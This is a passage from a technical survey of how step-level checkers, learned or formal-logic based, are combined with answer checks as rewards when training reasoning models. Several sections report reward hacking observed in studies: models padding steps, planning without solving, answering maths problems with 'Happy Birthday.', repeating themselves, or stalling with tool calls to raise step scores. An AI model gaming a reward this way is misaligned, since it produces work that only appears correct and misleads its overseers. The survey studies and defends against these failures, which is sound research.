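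The label on another of the 26 looks doubtful. The problem concerns 1,985 numbers with no prime factor above 23, which fall into 512 classes. Step 5 claims that $n$ such numbers contain at least $(n-512)/2$ separate pairs from the same class. The Lean code failed at this step, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that the prose doesn't justify the count. But the prose does contain an argument that while more than 512 numbers remain, two must share a class, so one can set that pair aside and repeat. This argument seems sufficient, and all four commercial models accepted the step. The first step that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol flagged was step 6, which identifies each pair by the square root of its product and could therefore count two pairs as one.

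The small checker also makes plain mistakes. It accepted a proof that relied on an algebraic identity with a wrong coefficient, an error that all four commercial models caught.

On PRMBench, all the stronger checkers score between 47% and 49%, but they differ widely on other benchmarks. Ambiguous labels might explain this, but nobody has tested it here. ProcessBench no longer separates the best checkers either, since three of the commercial models score within half a point of each other. *Hard2Verify* and IMO-GradingBench are more informative benchmarks, where the commercial models lead by 8 to 19 points.

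Even a checker with the highest score on IMO-GradingBench, about 85%, can accept many incorrect proofs, because only about 30% of the benchmark's proofs are correct. If the checker is right about 85% of the correct proofs and 85% of the incorrect ones, then out of 100 proofs it accepts about 25 correct ones and 11 incorrect ones, so nearly a third of the proofs it accepts are wrong. At the small LeanPRM checker's score of 66%, more than half of the accepted proofs would be wrong. When that checker picked one of 16 proofs for each problem, it chose a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

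## Combining step judgments and the final answer in one reward

A step checker scores each step of a solution, while group-relative training in its usual form needs one reward for the whole output. Developers therefore have to decide how to combine the step scores, and how to combine the result with the check of the final answer. Both choices matter because training reinforces whatever raises the reward, including behaviour that nobody meant to reward.

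### Turning many step scores into one

The usual options are to add the step scores, average them, take the lowest or multiply them. The table applies each rule to four solutions in which a sound step scores 0.95 and a flawed step scores 0.10.

| Solution | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sound steps | 4.75 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 20 sound steps | 19.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
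| 4 sound steps, 1 flawed | 3.90 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 19 sound steps, 1 flawed | 18.15 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Summing the step scores rewards extra steps. The 20-step solution with an error scores almost four times as much as the sound five-step solution, so a model can gain more by padding its solutions than by reasoning correctly.

Averaging the step scores doesn't directly reward length, but padding can still hide an error. Adding fifteen easy steps to the flawed five-step solution raises its average from 0.78 to 0.91. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) added the average step score to the answer reward while training Qwen2.5-Math models. The outputs kept getting longer and more repetitive, and accuracy fell below that of a model trained with the answer reward alone.

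Multiplying step scores penalizes longer solutions, so twenty sound steps can score less than half as much as five. This makes sense if each score is the probability that the step is correct, since a longer argument has more steps that could be wrong. It works well enough for choosing among finished solutions, as Lightman and colleagues did, but as a training reward it encourages the model to skip steps or pack several inferences into one. The penalty almost disappears when the scores are very high. Twenty steps at 0.999 each still give a product of 0.98.

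Padding a solution with extra steps can't raise its minimum step score, and length doesn't lower it as long as every step scores well. But the minimum depends only on the worst step, so a solution with one error gets the same score as a solution with four.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared the sum and the minimum in training. They trained a step checker on PRM800K's human labels and used its scores to train Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 problems from MATH. In the sum version, each step gets credit for its own score and all later ones. In the minimum version, the program first rescales the score $r_i$ of each step:

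$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}} \cdot r_i$$

A small value of $T$ puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With $T = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 become about 0.0003, 0.0007 and 0.0999. Each step's credit is the sum of its own rescaled score and those of all later steps, so all three steps get about 0.1, the score of the worst step. Any steps after the worst one get almost no credit.

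A nine-step output from their training run shows the difference. Its first three steps only discuss how to approach the problem. The sum gave those steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gave all six solution steps negative credits. Training on these credits teaches a model to plan without solving the problem. The minimum gave all nine steps negative credits, with the lowest at the first incorrect step.

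With the sum, training collapsed after 25 updates. After 80 updates, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged around 30% accuracy on five maths benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates and average accuracy reached 49.3%.

### Adding the answer check

Let $P$ be the combined step score, between 0 and 1, and let $O$ be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. There are several ways to join them:

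- A weighted sum, $\lambda P + (1-\lambda)O$, lets a high score on one partly make up for a low score on the other.
- A product, $P \times O$, requires both.
- A gate, $O + O \times P$, counts the step score only if the answer is right.
- A fallback uses only the answers if the group contains both right and wrong ones, and turns to the step scores if every answer is wrong.

The next table applies these rules to the four outputs for 16/64, where the right option is B. It assumes a perfect step checker, so $P$ is 1 for the two outputs that divide correctly and 0 for the other two. Each cell gives the reward, with the group-relative advantage in brackets.

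| Rule | Divides correctly, writes B | Cancels the sixes, writes B | Divides correctly, writes A | Makes a false claim, writes A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.00) |
| Steps only | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−1.00) | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−1.00) |
| Weighted sum, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 1 (+1.41) | 0.5 (0) | 0.5 (0) | 0 (−1.41) |
| Weighted sum, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1 (+1.10) | 0.9 (+0.88) | 0.1 (−0.88) | 0 (−1.10) |
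| Product | 1 (+1.73) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Gate | 2 (+1.51) | 1 (+0.30) | 0 (−0.90) | 0 (−0.90) |
| Fallback | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.00) |

Every rule favours the fully correct output. Scoring only the steps discourages the cancelling trick, but it also rewards an output with the wrong letter. An equally weighted sum leaves the trick about as likely as before. Of these rules, only the product discourages all three outputs that are not fully correct.

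The gate still reinforces the trick in this group, because an output that cancels the sixes earns a higher reward than the two wrong answers. Once the model always answers correctly, the gate discourages the trick. If two outputs divide correctly and two cancel the sixes, all four with the letter B, their rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the trick gets an advantage of −1. Answer-only training would give all four the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from that group. The fallback never discourages the trick, because it ignores the steps whenever any answer in the group is right.

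The product gives a solution with a slip in the last line the same zero reward as complete nonsense, and a single mistake by the checker can reduce a good solution's reward to zero. Suppose 5% of outputs have valid reasoning and the right answer. With a perfect checker, 34% of groups of eight contain at least one output that earns a reward. If the checker wrongly rejects a fifth of the good outputs, the share falls to 28%.

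Group-relative training can cancel the effect of giving the step score a small weight. If every answer in a group is wrong, each reward is $\lambda P$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes $\lambda$. Step scores of 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58 produce advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 whether $\lambda$ is 0.9 or 0.01. On the hardest questions, tiny differences between step scores therefore determine everything the model learns from the reward.

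To avoid rewarding fluent but wrong solutions, *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes centring the step scores of wrong outputs around zero. The scores then rank these outputs against each other without raising their average reward. *Beyond Correctness* instead filters outputs by whether the step scores and the answer check agree. Filtering gave higher accuracy than answer-only training, while adding the average step score to the reward gave lower accuracy.

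### Why training exploits learned step scores

A checker that is good at choosing between finished solutions can still fail as a reward, because training on its scores can make the outputs that fool it more common. Choosing between solutions doesn't have this effect, since the model that writes them stays the same. Suppose 1% of outputs contain a stock phrase that the checker overrates, and each round of training doubles the odds of that phrase. After seven rounds, more than half of the outputs contain it. By then the outputs may also look quite different from the solutions the checker learned from, which makes its scores less reliable.

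Cheng and colleagues observed this in several forms besides planning without solving. In one version of their method, the program subtracted an average score at every step, so an output with more steps lost more. The model learned to write its whole solution as a single step, which left no separate steps to check.

Even with the minimum, training on step scores alone failed after about 270 updates. The model began answering maths problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The checker scores each step without access to the steps that follow, so it gave high scores to these empty but harmless openings.

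Checking answers on a small share of the problems prevented this. Cheng and colleagues used step scores on all 8,000 problems and supplied reference answers for about 800 of them. Average accuracy reached 53.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on answers alone with all 8,000 references. Most of that lead comes from AMC23, a small benchmark on which each question is worth 2.5 points. On the other four benchmarks, the combination averaged 46.0% and answers alone averaged 45.3%. The combination also scored highest with two other Qwen models, beating answers alone by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

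The answer check doesn't always help, however. When the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores, training collapsed after 365 updates. Once long, repetitive outputs that still ended in the right answer started to appear, the model learned to repeat itself within five updates. These outputs passed the answer check, and the step checker's training data contained no such repetition. Giving them no reward didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detection program missed.

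Agents that use tools can exploit step scores too. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a model trained to edit video with rewards for each turn and for the final result. After 30 updates, the step reward was still rising while the outcome reward fell. The model kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before producing a final result. Lowering the weight of the step reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem and kept the step reward's guidance early in training.

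### Scoring the reasoning only when the answer is right

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, apply the gate to programming. The model writes its reasoning and then its code, and a program runs the code on test cases. The reward is

$$R = F + O + O \times P$$

where $F$ is 1 if the output follows the required format, $O$ is 1 if the code passes every test, and $P$ is a score between 0 and 1 for the reasoning. A correctly formatted output gets 1 if its code fails, however good the reasoning looks, and between 2 and 3 if its code passes.

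The reasoning score comes from a separate reward model, which judges the reasoning as a whole instead of step by step. To train it, the researchers had a language model write reasoning for a programming problem, then an improved version and a deliberately worse one. The versions differed in factual accuracy, logical rigour and coherence. The reward model learned to score the better version in each pair higher.

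The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on about 24,000 programming problems, with eight outputs per problem. Its average score on four programming benchmarks was 50.4% before training, 54.9% after training without the reasoning score and 57.4% after training with it. They used the same reward model to train a maths model, which averaged 51.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 48.0% when trained without the reasoning score. The two versions of the maths model tied on MATH-500, and part of the lead came from AIME 2024, where the difference was only two questions.

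A later version of the paper tests whether the gate is necessary. Adding the reasoning score to every output, right or wrong, gave the worst results. The reasoning scores climbed to almost 1.0 within 50 updates while the code stopped improving. Weighting the reasoning score by the share of tests passed worked better, but not as well as the strict gate.

The reward model is weak. Given pairs of better and worse reasoning, it picked the better one 62.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The gate limits the harm from its mistakes, since the reward model can only affect how strongly training favours code that already works. The benchmarks measure whether the code passes its tests, so they don't show how much the reasoning improved.

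### Scoring the steps only when every answer is wrong

The fallback rule is for questions that are too hard for answer-only training. If all the outputs for a question are wrong, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found this for 45.6% of MATH problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and for 39.9% after one pass of training. On DAPO-MATH, a harder set, the figures were 82.9% and 78.2%.

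VeriGate samples eight outputs per question and checks their answers. If some are right and some wrong, it computes the usual advantages from the answers. If all are right, it does nothing. If all are wrong, a step checker gives each step $j$ of output $i$ a score $r_{i,j}$. The program adds each step's score to those of the later steps in the same output, then normalises the results across the group:

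$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)}$$

where $\bar{c}$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the sums in the group. Adding the later scores gives an early step credit for making good later steps possible.

This is nearly the same as the step-score version in *DeepSeekMath*, except that *DeepSeekMath* normalises the scores before adding them. Adding first can reward longer outputs. Suppose a group contains two wrong outputs, one with two steps and one with six, and the checker scores every step 0.5. If the scores are added first, the first step of the long output gets an advantage of +1.73, while the first step of the short one gets −0.58.

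Agrawal and colleagues argue that VeriGate is hard to exploit because the advantages don't change if all the sums in a group shift by the same amount or grow by the same factor. They are right about the advantages, but this doesn't rule out the length effect. If a model learns a style that raises every step score by 0.1, the first sum rises by 0.6 in a six-step output but by only 0.2 in a two-step output.

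The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct over six maths benchmarks after training on MATH with different rewards.

| Training reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answers only (GRPO) | 24.8 |
| Answers only (DrGRPO) | 26.6 |
| Product of step scores | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, used only when all answers are wrong | 26.7 |
| VeriGate without the gate, so step scores only | 21.7 |
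| VeriGate without adding the later step scores | 25.3 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

The gate helped both ways of combining the step scores. It raised the product from 10.0% to 26.7%, slightly better than either answer-only method, and VeriGate from 21.7% to 27.8%. It also cut the difference between the two from almost 12 points to about one. VeriGate's lead over the answer-only methods was small, at 3.0 points over GRPO and 1.2 over DrGRPO. For the 7-billion-parameter model, VeriGate averaged 43.6% and GRPO 42.0%.

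Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% and 12% for the two models. These are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark, so a small improvement on a low score can raise the average a lot. Most of the 12% comes from AIME, where one more correct answer out of 30 raised the larger model's score from 6.67% to 10%, a relative gain of 50%.

Their clearest evidence of exploitation comes from scoring the same outputs with two checkers. On hard problems, the model trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 with the checker used in training, but only 0.03 with *Math-Shepherd*'s checker. The model trained with VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both models answered fewer than 2% of these problems correctly. The first model had apparently learned to score well with one particular checker. Its high-scoring wrong outputs tended to be longer and have more steps than its low-scoring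 wrong outputs, so the product's penalty on length didn't prevent padding.

Agrawal and colleagues take VeriGate's higher score from the second checker as a sign of better reasoning. But *Math-Shepherd*'s checker measures how likely the steps are to lead to the correct answer, not whether they are valid.

### Steps, answers and mixtures on a small model

Unlike these two experiments, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compares a full range of weights between steps and answers, using Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K's school word problems. A program, rather than a learned checker, compares the calculations in the model's output with those in the reference solution, and the step reward is the share of the model's steps that match. Outputs with more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference receive a penalty.

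Accuracy in the table covers all 1,319 test questions. The other two measures cover a sample of 45, and the researchers report them for only some of the models. Trace validity is the share of outputs whose reasoning is free of contradictions, invalid transformations and unsupported jumps. The last column shows the average gap between the number of steps in the output and the number in the reference.

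| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Trace validity | Difference in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1 | 0.56 | 3.0 |
| Steps only | 63.7 | 0.22 | 6.5 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1 | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4 | – | – |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3 | – | – |
| Answer only | 53.8 | 0.40 | 3.6 |

Training on step rewards alone produced the most accurate model but the worst reasoning. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which reports that step-only training produced more valid steps and lengths closer to the reference. The step-only model wrote long outputs that often contradicted themselves, while the model trained only on answers wrote shorter ones with more faulty derivations. Adding a 10% weight on the answer lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and raised trace validity from 0.22 to 0.60.

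The step reward only checks numbers, which helps explain the low validity. A line can contain the expected calculation and still contradict the line before it. The reward also isn't independent of the final answer, since the last calculation in a GSM8K reference solution usually produces that answer. The step reward in Palandye and colleagues' comparison is therefore closer to partial credit for matching arithmetic than to a check of validity.

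The sample is also small. The validity figures correspond to 10 valid outputs out of 45 for steps only, 18 for answer only and 27 for the mixture. The gap between 10 and 18 could be chance, but the gap between 10 and 27 probably isn't. Each reward had only one training run, so it is unclear whether a 10% weight on steps does worse than no step reward.

### DeepSeek-R1's decision not to use step scores

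The developers of one of the first successful reasoning models had tried process reward models and given up on them. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), they list the method under "Unsuccessful Attempts" and give three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and people can't label at the necessary scale.
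- A learned checker "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the training process.

The team found that process reward models could help rank finished answers or guide a search, but their benefit in reinforcement learning was small relative to the extra computation they required. The team also said that its failure didn't prove the method couldn't work.

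They did reward one property of the chain of thought, the share of words in the target language, because the model tended to mix languages. Adding this share to the accuracy reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance.

Later methods have made the most progress on reward hacking. The gate in *Posterior-GRPO*, VeriGate's fallback and the occasional answer checks used by Cheng and colleagues all limit how much a model can gain by exploiting the checker's errors. Checkers that write out their reasoning have also become better at judging steps, although they take more compute to run.

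The definition of a step is still a weak point. VeriGate starts a new step at every blank line, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that poor divisions can weaken its feedback. Fan, Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring the reasoning as a whole, but this can't show the model which part was wrong.

These experiments also don't show that step scores would have helped DeepSeek, because they used much smaller models and shorter outputs. None of the trained models had more than about 7 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. Outputs were at most 512 or 2,048 tokens long in the VeriGate experiments, about 4,000 in *Posterior-GRPO* and 8,192 in *Stop Summation*, while DeepSeek-R1's evaluations allowed 32,768.

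### Whether outcome feedback is enough in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, apart from factors that are polynomial in the number of steps. This is surprising because step feedback seems to contain much more information than a single result at the end.

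In their setting, a solution has $H$ steps, and each step $a$ taken in a situation $s$ has a true reward $r^*(s,a)$. With step feedback, the learner sees every one of these rewards. With outcome feedback, it sees only their sum. The learner then looks for a reward function $\hat{r}$ whose step rewards add up as closely as possible to the observed totals. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

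$$|J_{\hat{r}}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}$$

The left side is the error in estimating how good the policy $\pi$ is. $J(\pi)$ is its average true reward, and $J_{\hat{r}}(\pi)$ is its average reward according to the learned function. On the right, $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of solutions in the data and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The coverage $C(\pi)$ is the largest factor by which the policy takes any step in any situation more often than the policy that produced the data. The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant.

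The result is surprising because errors in the learned step rewards could cancel out. If $\hat{r}$ overrates one step by 0.3 and underrates the next by 0.3, the total is still right. But when many solutions pass through the same situation, with different steps before and after it, their totals can all be right only if the errors before it add up to nearly the same amount in every solution, and so do the errors after it. $\hat{r}$ will then also give roughly the right total for a policy that combines these parts in new ways.

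The theorem needs several conditions:

- The outcome is the sum of the true step rewards.
- The candidate reward functions include the true one.
- The solutions are independent samples from one fixed policy. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie leave training that keeps collecting new outputs, as GRPO does, to future work.
- The data cover the situations and steps that the new policy will encounter, so that $C(\pi)$ isn't too large.

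The polynomial factor can be large in practice. To keep the same error bound, the amount of data has to grow in proportion to $H^3$, so a solution with twice as many steps needs eight times as much data.

The coverage condition is a bigger problem for language models. The situation before a step is the whole text so far, and two long chains of thought rarely have the same text before a step. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 particular steps, $C(\pi)$ reaches $2^{20}$, or about a million. The paper acknowledges that for models that write one token at a time, coverage of steps essentially becomes coverage of entire outputs. Standard guarantees for step feedback also depend on coverage, so the comparison still holds, but neither kind of guarantee is then much help in estimating how much data a model needs.

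Rewarding each step by the chance of success after it, as estimated by sampling continuations, can lead to a bad policy. Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 at the start. A correct three-step solution might have chances of 0.5, 0.6 and 1 after its steps, for a total reward of 2.1. A wrong four-step solution with chances of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0 gets 2.7, because its chance of success stayed high for longer. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that if each step is rewarded by the change in the chance of success instead, the best policy under this reward is also the best policy for the original goal. In this example, the changes add up to +0.5 for the correct solution and −0.5 for the wrong one.

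Neither result covers validity as a requirement separate from the answer. The output that divides by 16 and the output that cancels the sixes both end in B, so an answer key gives them the same total reward. If the true step rewards depended on validity, the totals would differ, and the first condition would fail. More data wouldn't help, because the labels don't show whether the steps are valid. If the true reward depends only on the answer, the theorem can apply, but then cancelling the sixes is as good as dividing by 16. Rewarding each step for the change in the chance of success has the same flaw, since cancelling the sixes makes the right answer almost certain.

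The theorem could apply to the validity of the reasoning if the outcome label covered it, for instance if a grader passed a solution only when every step was sound. In Lightman and colleagues' small experiment, such labels still did worse than step labels for the same solutions. The theorem is consistent with this gap because it holds only up to polynomial factors and assumes a particular way of learning from the totals.

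## Checking each step by formal logic

A model trained with a learned step checker can learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. If the model writes its steps in formal logic, a program can instead check whether each step follows from its premises. The program needs no labelled examples, and a confident tone or a stock phrase doesn't affect the result. Several papers from 2026 use these results as training rewards.

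### Testing whether a step follows

A conclusion follows from its premises if there is no possible situation in which the premises are all true and the conclusion is false. To test this, a program joins the premises that a step cites to the negation of the step's conclusion. It then passes the whole set to a solver, which searches for a situation that makes every statement in the set true. Any situation it finds is a counterexample, and the step fails. If the solver proves that there is none, the step follows. For cited premises $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_k$ and conclusion $c$, the step passes if

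$$\varphi_1 \land \dots \land \varphi_k \land \neg c$$

can't be true.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, give the example of a model that infers that Alex lacks access because Alex is not a manager. Suppose the premises are that managers have access, that engineers have access, and that Alex is an engineer and not a manager. In the faulty step, the model cites the rule about managers and the fact that Alex isn't one, and concludes that Alex lacks access. The negated conclusion is that Alex has access.

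| Alex is a manager | Alex has access | "If Alex is a manager, Alex has access" | "Alex is not a manager" | Negated conclusion: "Alex has access" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | false | true |
| yes | no | false | false | false |
| no | yes | true | true | true |
| no | no | true | true | false |

In the third row, all three statements are true, but the step doesn't follow, because Alex could have access without being a manager. Logicians call this mistake denying the antecedent.

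A correct step cites the rule about engineers and the fact that Alex is an engineer, and concludes that Alex has access. The negated conclusion is that Alex lacks access. The two premises imply that Alex has access, so they and the negated conclusion cannot all be true, and the step passes.

The test uses only the premises that the step cites, so a true conclusion fails if the step leaves out a premise it needs. If a step cites contradictory premises, such as "Alex has access" and "Alex lacks access", the solver will accept any conclusion, because no situation makes both premises true.

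The test also ignores the reason a model gives for a step. A solver that can do arithmetic would accept "16/64 = 1/4" from a model that had cancelled the sixes, because the equation is true. To catch this error, a program also has to check the rule given for the step.

### How PROOF-R1 rewards steps

Zhang, Mao and colleagues propose PROOF-R1, a method that checks both the reasoning and the final answer. They trained models on ProverQA, a set of logic puzzles generated with the help of a theorem prover. Each puzzle gives its premises in English and as formulas, and the model must decide whether a statement is true, false or uncertain.

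The model first reasons in ordinary prose and then writes a list of structured steps. Each step contains the premises or earlier steps it relies on, one conclusion written as a formula, and the name of one of eight inference rules. For example, "implication elimination" derives B from A and "if A then B". The last entry must match the formula of the answer the model chose.

A program goes through the list in order and gives each step a reward:

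- 0 if the step is malformed.
- 0.1 if it is well formed but doesn't follow from what it cites.
- 0.3 if it follows, but doesn't fit the rule it names or makes no progress. Repeating an earlier conclusion, restating a premise and stating a tautology all count as no progress.
- 1.0 if it passes every check.

Later steps can rely only on conclusions that the solver has accepted. In one puzzle, a man called Jayceon either has raw talent or is dedicated, but not both. He has no raw talent, so he must be dedicated. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct concluded that he was not dedicated, relied on this in its next step, and got the wrong answer. The solver rejects the conclusion about dedication, so the next step, which relies on it, also fails. After training, the model concluded that he was dedicated and got the right answer.

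With this restriction, the individual checks together prove the final conclusion. If every step follows from the original premises or from conclusions that have already passed, then the final conclusion follows from the original premises. Zhang, Mao and colleagues prove this by induction, assuming that the premises are consistent, the formulas accurately translate the English, and the solver works correctly.

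They tested that last assumption by rechecking 31,588 steps with other programs. Z3, the solver they used in training, gave the same result as another solver, cvc5, on all 30,934 steps where both gave a verdict. The remaining 654 steps had faulty input, such as a formula that the program couldn't read.

PROOF-R1 also rewards the final answer, but only the steps that support it share in this reward. The program starts at the last entry, finds the steps it cites, then the steps those cite, and so on back to the premises. A step outside this chain gets no credit for the answer, even if the step is valid. For an ordinary step, leaving out some smaller adjustments, the advantage is

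$$A = 3\,(R - b) + m\,\hat{A}$$

where $R$ is the step's own reward, and $b$ is a running average of recent rewards for steps that named the same rule, kept between 0.3 and 0.7. $\hat{A}$ is the usual group-relative advantage for the answer, and $m$ is 1 if the answer rests on the step and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose half the outputs in a group have the right answer, so $\hat{A}$ is +1 for those outputs, and let $b$ be 0.5. The steps in an output with the right answer then get these advantages:

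| Step | Answer rests on it | Answer doesn't rest on it |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't follow | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Follows, but doesn't fit its rule | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Passes every check | +2.5 | +1.5 |

Answer-only training would give all of these steps +1. PROOF-R1 can discourage an invalid step even when it leads to the right answer, but it doesn't always. If only one output in a group of eight is right, its answer advantage is about 2.65, and an invalid step that the answer depends on gets about +1.45. So a lucky guess on a hard question can still reinforce bad logic, unless the adjustments left out of the formula prevent it.

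The prose before the list gets no advantage from either part of the reward. PROOF-R1 trains the model to write better structured steps, and any improvement in the prose is a side effect.

### What PROOF-R1 improved

Zhang, Mao and colleagues report the share of individual steps that pass, not the share of whole proofs. The next table compares PROOF-R1 with answer-only training and with PRoSFI, an earlier method that they rebuilt from its description because its code wasn't public.

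| Model and puzzles | Training | Right answers (%) | Steps that follow (%) | Steps that pass the rule check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all | Answer only | 47.3 | 68.1 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all | PRoSFI | 59.6 | 62.6 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all | PROOF-R1 | 62.8 | 70.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, hard | Answer only | 90.3 | 91.1 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, hard | PRoSFI | 92.1 | 92.9 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, hard | PROOF-R1 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 90.2 |

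The biggest improvement is in the rule check, and part of it may come from learning to label steps correctly, since answer-only training gives a model no feedback on which rule name fits. The share of steps that logically follow rose by only about two points in both comparisons, and for Qwen2.5-7B it was already 67.6% before any training on the puzzles. But on the hard puzzles, that model's share was 58.7% with PROOF-R1 and 48.9% with answer-only training, so better labelling doesn't explain all of the improvement.

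Many proofs can fail even when most steps pass. If steps passed the rule check independently, a five-step proof by Qwen3-8B on the hard puzzles would pass in full 60% of the time with PROOF-R1 and 21% with answer-only training. The true figures are probably higher, because a step that cites a failed step also fails, so failures cluster in the same proofs.

On the hard puzzles, 93.6% of Qwen3-8B's steps followed logically with the full method, compared with 82.5% without the step rewards. Removing only the backward trace left the share of valid steps at 93.6% but lowered the share of correct answers from 92.6% to 89.6%.

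The trained models also did better on FOLIO, a set of human-written logic problems. After training, the share of Qwen3-8B's reasoning steps that followed logically rose from 64.5% to 82.6%, but the model got only three more right answers out of 153.

### One verdict for the whole chain

Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, introduced PRoSFI. Its structured steps look much like PROOF-R1's, but the whole output gets a single reward:

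- 1.0 if the answer is right and every step passes.
- 0.3 if the answer is right but some step fails.
- 0.1 if the answer is wrong but the format is correct.
- 0 otherwise.

If the cancelled sixes count as a failed step, the four outputs for 16/64 get rewards of 1.0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which give advantages of +1.69, −0.20, −0.74 and −0.74. Training therefore discourages the cancelling trick, which had an advantage of +0.30 under the gate in *Posterior-GRPO*. But this requires a fully verified output in the group. If two outputs get 0.3 and two get 0.1, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as in answer-only training. A right answer with nine valid steps out of ten also gets the same reward as one with no valid steps.

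Chen, Zhou and Zhang first prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write a Lean proof after its reasoning. Few of the proofs compiled, and those that did often consisted of one general-purpose command for simplifying the goal, which had little to do with the model's argument. In PRoSFI, the model instead writes each step's conclusion and the premises it follows from, and a separate prover finds the proof of that step.

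After answer-only training, the model answered 91.3% of ProverQA's hard puzzles correctly, but a judge model found both the answer and the reasoning correct in only 22.0% of outputs. About three quarters of the right answers therefore came with faulty reasoning. With PRoSFI, 93.0% of the answers were right, and 76.1% of outputs had both right. On a harder set of 128 puzzles, the share with both right was 11.9% after answer-only training and 56.1% with PRoSFI.

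Chen, Zhou and Zhang removed the puzzles whose answer is "uncertain", so the only possible answers are true and false, which makes false positives more likely. Their judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They checked its judgments of 20 outputs by hand and found them correct, except that it was slightly too strict on outputs from PRoSFI.

The results were similar on puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. On puzzles with eight islanders, more than any training puzzle had, the share of outputs with a right answer and valid reasoning rose from 47.9% to 80.9%.

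The experiments with PRoSFI and PROOF-R1 produced very different results for answer-only training. With the same 7-billion-parameter model and ProverQA's hard puzzles, it gave 91.3% right answers for Chen, Zhou and Zhang but 23.5% for Zhang, Mao and colleagues, which is worse than guessing among three options. The puzzles weren't identical, since only PROOF-R1's included "uncertain" answers. Zhang, Mao and colleagues also required the structured format from every model and trained only a small set of added weights. Their answer-only model seems to have been a weak baseline, so PROOF-R1's lead of more than 15 points in right answers over all the puzzles probably overstates the benefit of checking steps. The comparison on Qwen3-8B is more informative because answer-only training worked well there.

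### Rewards from Lean

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to check longer pieces of reasoning. For each question, the model argues separately that the statement is true, that it is false, and that the premises don't settle it. The arguments for "true" and "false" each come with a Lean proof, unless the model decides that no proof exists. The model then chooses an answer.

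The whole output gets an advantage based on whether the answer is right and the format is correct. Each argument also gets its own advantage, which applies only to the tokens in that argument. This second advantage depends on whether the argument's verdict is right, whether Lean accepts the proof, and whether the verdict agrees with both the proof and the final answer. If the statement is true and the model answers "true" but its proof fails, the argument for "true" earns credit for the right verdict but none for the proof or for consistency.

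A failed proof doesn't show that a statement is unprovable, because the model may have written a bad proof. VeriLogic therefore gives no verification reward to the argument for "unknown", even when both proofs fail.

The average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on six logic benchmarks shows where the gains come from.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| English problems, no training | 80.7 |
| Problems with a Lean version, no training | 90.0 |
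| Lean version, training on random rewards | 91.9 |
| Lean version, training on answer and format | 92.7 |
| Lean version, training with rewards for each argument | 93.7 |
| The same, with repair of failed proofs at test time | 96.5 |

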